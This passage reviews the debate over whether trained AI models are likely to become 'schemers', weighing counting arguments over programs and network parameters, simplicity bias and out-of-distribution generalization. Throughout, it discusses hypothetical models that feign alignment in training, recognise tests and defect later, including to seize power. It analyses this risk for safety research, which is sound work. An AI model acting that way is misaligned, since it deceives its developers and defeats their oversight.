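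Carlsmith replies that explicit goals explain some behaviour well. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. In his view, if models plan as strategically as people do, their goals are real enough for his purposes. This dispute affects what we should count, but even if a network has a distinct part that represents its goal, the possible goals needn't be equally likely.

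### Counting programs

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had made earlier versions of the argument. In the comments on the essay, he agreed that counting functions doesn't work and said he had never meant to do that. He counts programs, weighted as in the coding theorem, so that all the programs beginning with a given $n$ bits have a total probability of $2^{-n}$.

The numbers in this table are invented to show how the count works:

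| What the program does | Variants | Probability of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fits the data with a simple rule (100 bits) | 1 | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-100}$ |
| Memorizes the data (200 bits) and answers arbitrarily elsewhere (50 bits) | $2^{50}$ | $2^{-250}$ | $2^{-200}$ |
| Pursues one aligned goal (30 bits) | 1 | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-30}$ |
| Pursues some long-term goal (10 bits), with any content (40 bits) | $2^{40}$ | $2^{-50}$ | $2^{-10}$ |

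The memorizing program has $2^{50}$ variants, but each must specify 50 more bits, which makes it $2^{50}$ times less likely. The two effects cancel, and the simple rule is more likely because it needs fewer bits to begin with. The overfitting argument's first premise, that there are few ways to implement a simple rule, is false because we can add any amount of irrelevant material to a program without changing what it does.

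The same bookkeeping can favour schemers. Hubinger assumes that all the models have the same knowledge of the world and the same search procedure, so that only their goals differ. An aligned goal takes $a$ bits. A long-term goal takes $l$ bits to make it long-term and $b$ more to give it a content, but any content will do. Hence

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{aligned})} = \frac{2^b \times 2^{-(l+b)}}{2^{-a}} = 2^{a-l}.$$

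In the table, each schemer is a million times less likely than the aligned model, but schemers as a group are a million times more likely. If $l$ were 40 instead of 10, the aligned model would be about 1,000 times more likely than all the schemers combined. Schemers as a group are more likely only if $l$ is smaller than $a$, which Hubinger assumes.

Another commenter objected that more than one goal might earn high reward without scheming, since many quantities could track reward closely in training. Models with these goals needn't be aligned, but they wouldn't be schemers. If there are $2^c$ equally simple goals of this kind, their total probability is $2^{-(a-c)}$. In the table's example, about a million of them would make the two groups equally probable. Hubinger accepted the objection.

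### Does the count carry over to neural networks?

Belrose saw no reason why arguments about Turing machines should apply to deep learning. Training searches over the parameters of a network with a fixed size, structure and running time, not over programs of every length. Giving short programs exponentially more probability is also a substantive assumption, even if it follows from treating each bit as a coin toss. Belrose was willing to accept that Solomonoff's prior might lead to scheming, but took this as a reason not to model neural networks with it.

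Belrose seems right on this point. Program length already fails to predict how rare parity is in wide ReLU networks, so we can't use it reliably to compare $a$ with $l$.

Hubinger had used Solomonoff's prior to expose the mistake in the overfitting argument, not to claim that networks follow it. He said he would gladly count over actual network parameters if anyone understood them well enough. Belrose thought the known counting arguments over parameters, circuits or Turing machines were all much weaker than the one over functions that the essay attacks. The claim that schemers fill more of parameter space than honest models is empirical and could easily be false.

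A network has many equivalent parameter settings, as a critic pointed out after Hubinger spoke in an earlier talk as if there were only one perfectly aligned model. This is less of a problem for parameter counts than it seems, because reordering the hidden units, for example, multiplies the counts of schemers and honest models by the same factor, which cancels from the odds.

In Buzaglo and colleagues' count of redundant weights, each additional weight that a function needs lowers the share of parameter space it is guaranteed to occupy. If a weight has 16 possible values, the share falls by a factor of 16, or four bits. If scheming needs 1,000 weights that honest behaviour doesn't, the penalty is 4,000 bits, which is probably far larger than the differences in Hubinger's argument. The count gives only a lower bound, so it can't establish the actual odds, but it does show that the argument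 depends heavily on the assumption of identical search procedures.

Another comment on the AI Optimists essay proposes a count that more closely resembles a network. It supposes that a model predicts many consequences of each action, and that its goal is a weighted sum of these predictions. Randomly chosen weights will almost never produce a goal that tracks reward closely. With 1,000 independent predictions of equal variance, the probability of a correlation above 0.9 with any particular target is less than $10^{-360}$. A random goal is much more likely to depend on a mixture of long-run outcomes, and a model with such a goal could earn reward by scheming.

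The commenter didn't think this settled the matter. The example assumes that the model has a separate goal component, that its predictions take account of its own goal, and that it can't do well without reasoning explicitly about training. It also uses random weights, whereas gradient descent might push the weights towards reward before the model is able to scheme.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith defended the hazy counting argument without choosing a measure. In his analogy, Bob eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should assign a substantial probability to his eating Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob played golf last week, although his city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have misjudged his choice of leisure activity, but that tells us little about where he ate.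 Carlsmith thinks the same reasoning applies to SGD. The absence of overfitting shows that one count failed, but we may still not know which goals SGD favours.

The two cases are more closely connected than the analogy suggests. Golf has little to do with food, but overfitting and scheming both depend on how the same training process extends a function beyond its training data. If counting fails in one case, we should therefore trust it less in the other, although the failure doesn't show whether the estimate there is too high or too low.

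Carlsmith would take a more specific argument more seriously: the absence of overfitting may show that SGD prefers networks with some property that schemers lack. That property can't be "behaves the same way in training and afterwards", because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but the worry is that schemers might be simple. Hubinger considers the absence of overfitting a reason to expect scheming, because he sees deception as a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of training data.

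Some commenters also noticed that researchers kept the architectures and training methods that generalized well and dropped others. Good test accuracy is therefore partly a result of this selection, and is weaker evidence about properties that researchers didn't select for. One reply was that future systems will probably be trained with some form of SGD too. That is a good reason to expect them to generalize on familiar tasks, but it doesn't show whether the methods that produce high test accuracy also prevent hidden motives.

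### If the model can already plan

Scheming requires planning, and random networks can't plan, but a participant in a later discussion of the essay argues that this doesn't show that the prior favours honesty. The debate is about powerful systems, and if we assume that a system is a capable planner, we have already assumed that training overcame the prior against planning.

Bayes' rule supports this. Suppose for the moment that each bit of complexity halves a model's probability. If planning costs $p$ bits, and schemers and honest models need $s$ and $h$ bits on top of that, then

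$$\frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid \text{planner})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{planner})} = \frac{2^{-(p+s)}}{2^{-(p+h)}} = 2^{h-s}.$$

Schemers and honest planners both have to plan, so planning doesn't make schemers the more complex of the two, however complex it is. Only the things that schemers need and honest planners don't can do that, such as keeping track of what is true as well as what to tell the developers. The same participant grants that this takes more computation, though perhaps too little to matter.

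The argument doesn't apply to systems that can't scheme, as the participant says of the CoinRun agents. The probability it gives is also conditional on training having produced a planner with long-term goals, so we would have to multiply it by the chance of getting such a planner to find the chance that a training run produces a schemer. Even Hubinger considers scheming unlikely for a model that has only been through pretraining.

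### Are a schemer's goals simpler?

A different argument compares individual models instead of counting them. If SGD is biased toward simple models, and a schemer can have any long-term goal, then SGD can select a schemer whose goal is very simple to specify. A non-schemer needs a goal that earns reward directly, which may be more complicated.

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". One is the length the network's algorithm would have if rewritten in a language like Python. Another is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm, which he prefers because it doesn't depend on a choice of language. He sets aside a third, in which "simple" just means "likely", because it explains nothing.

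He then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complicated as honesty. Each concept takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. But a schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to represent what its developers want. So the only possible saving is in the parameters that connect the model's motivation to one concept instead of another.

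Specifying which of a model's concepts is its goal probably takes very few parameters. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one a unique address. At one parameter per bit, a schemer whose goal has the shortest possible address saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. Carlsmith presents this as a rough guide to intuition and expects a careful version to be tricky.

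Against the saving stands the cost of scheming itself. A schemer has to work out why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating, and this may take parameters of its own. Carlsmith considers the extra reasoning more important than the cheaper goal. He also doubts that SGD could select for simple goals as strongly as the argument needs:

- A strong enough preference would produce the simplest long-term goal available, regardless of what the training was about. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting hydrogen, which Carlsmith finds hard to believe.
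- Perhaps concepts that matter in training are easier to turn into goals. In that case the intended goal and reward itself get the same advantage.
- SGD would go on simplifying the schemer's goal while it schemed. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, because its goal wouldn't survive.

He concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, but that the difference may be very small.

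Belrose and Pope also parody this argument. In their parody, a network that overfits could compute a constant function everywhere outside its training set, which is simpler than generalizing, so SGD should prefer overfitting. Carlsmith answers that fitting the training data and then switching to something unrelated isn't simple, because the network must somehow mark where the training data end. A schemer also has to recognize when its situation has changed, but it may be able to do this with its general knowledge and planning instead of a special rule.

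### From bits to odds

If each parameter corresponds to one bit, and each extra bit halves the probability, a schemer that saves 50 parameters is $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely, even though 50 is a negligible share of a trillion parameters.

The second reading requires the prior to scale as $2^{-K}$ and training to sample from that prior. Take two models $A$ and $B$ that fit the data equally well. If the prior scales as $2^{-\alpha K}$ and $D$ is again the factor by which training raises a model's probability, then

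$$\log_2 \frac{P_{SGD}(A)}{P_{SGD}(B)} = \alpha\,(K_B - K_A) + \log_2 \frac{D_A}{D_B}.$$

A difference of $n$ bits gives odds of $2^n$ only if $\alpha = 1$ and the last term is zero. Carlsmith declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity. He finds one explanation for a simplicity bias most compelling, which is that a simpler algorithm leaves parameters free for other useful work. On that account, 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly affect the outcome.

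The measurements don't justify the conversion either, since simple functions can be rare and SGD closely matches the posterior on only some tasks. The choice of programming language alone can shift $K$ by more than 50 bits.

Even if the conversion were sound, using it would require a very precise estimate of how many bits scheming adds or saves overall. If a schemer's extra reasoning takes 60 bits and its simpler goal saves 50, the schemer is about 1,000 times less likely than its rival. If the reasoning takes 40 bits, it is about 1,000 times more likely. Nobody can estimate either quantity to within 20 bits, so the calculation could make us nearly certain of either answer.

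### Inputs outside the training distribution

A more basic difficulty is that the evidence for simplicity bias concerns how networks label inputs much like those in training. The held-out digits come from the same collection as the training digits, and the Boolean experiments split one table of inputs at random.

Let $D$ now stand for the inputs that resemble training, and let $f_D$ be the behaviour that a successful schemer and an honest model share on them. The prior probability of that behaviour is

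$$P(f_D) = \sum_{g\,=\,f_D \text{ on } D} P(g),$$

where the sum covers every function $g$ that agrees with $f_D$ on $D$, whatever it does elsewhere. Experiments on inputs in $D$ can estimate the left-hand side. The dispute about scheming is over how the right-hand side divides between functions that turn harmful outside $D$ and functions that don't. No measurement confined to $D$ can tell us that.

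This also limits the overfitting analogy. A test set exposes an overfitted network because the network makes mistakes on new inputs of a familiar kind, but a schemer does well on the test set as part of its strategy. Deep learning's success on held-out data refutes a uniform distribution over functions, but it doesn't justify Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less.

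The induced prior in principle covers every input, including a real opportunity to seize power, but nobody can in practice draw random networks until one of them is a capable planner and then check what it does with such an opportunity. The prior also does not cover motives as such, because the parameter-function map keeps only a network's outputs. Two networks with different internal goals count as the same function if they would act alike on every possible input.

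Belrose and Pope offer one argument from the measured bias that applies beyond $D$. They argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. Belrose repeated the point in the comments, citing the Gaussian-process approximation to the prior. Hubinger called this the kind of counting argument he likes, but found it hard to connect such low-level properties with deception.

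His doubt is reasonable. For Boolean inputs, if a function differs from a smooth one on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, its average sensitivity changes by at most $2\epsilon$. By that measure, a schemer that defects once in a million inputs would look almost as smooth as an honest model, though the exception might still lower its prior probability. Another commenter noted that language models also change their behaviour a great deal when a prompt changes slightly, so any initial smoothness doesn't prevent abrupt switches. In a fine-tuned model, pretraining may already have made the necessary distinctions easy to represent.

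Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what SGD actually favours should outweigh a counting argument. Hubinger cited *Sleeper Agents*, in which deceptive reasoning survived safety training in large models. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to deceive, so the results show how well deception persists, not how often it arises. The 2026 experiments on emergent misalignment are more relevant, because in them misbehaviour spread beyond what the fine-tuning data taught. Direct observations like this should outweigh a prior that nobody can calculate. Good behaviour in such tests is weaker evidence, since a schemer that recognized a test would behave well too.
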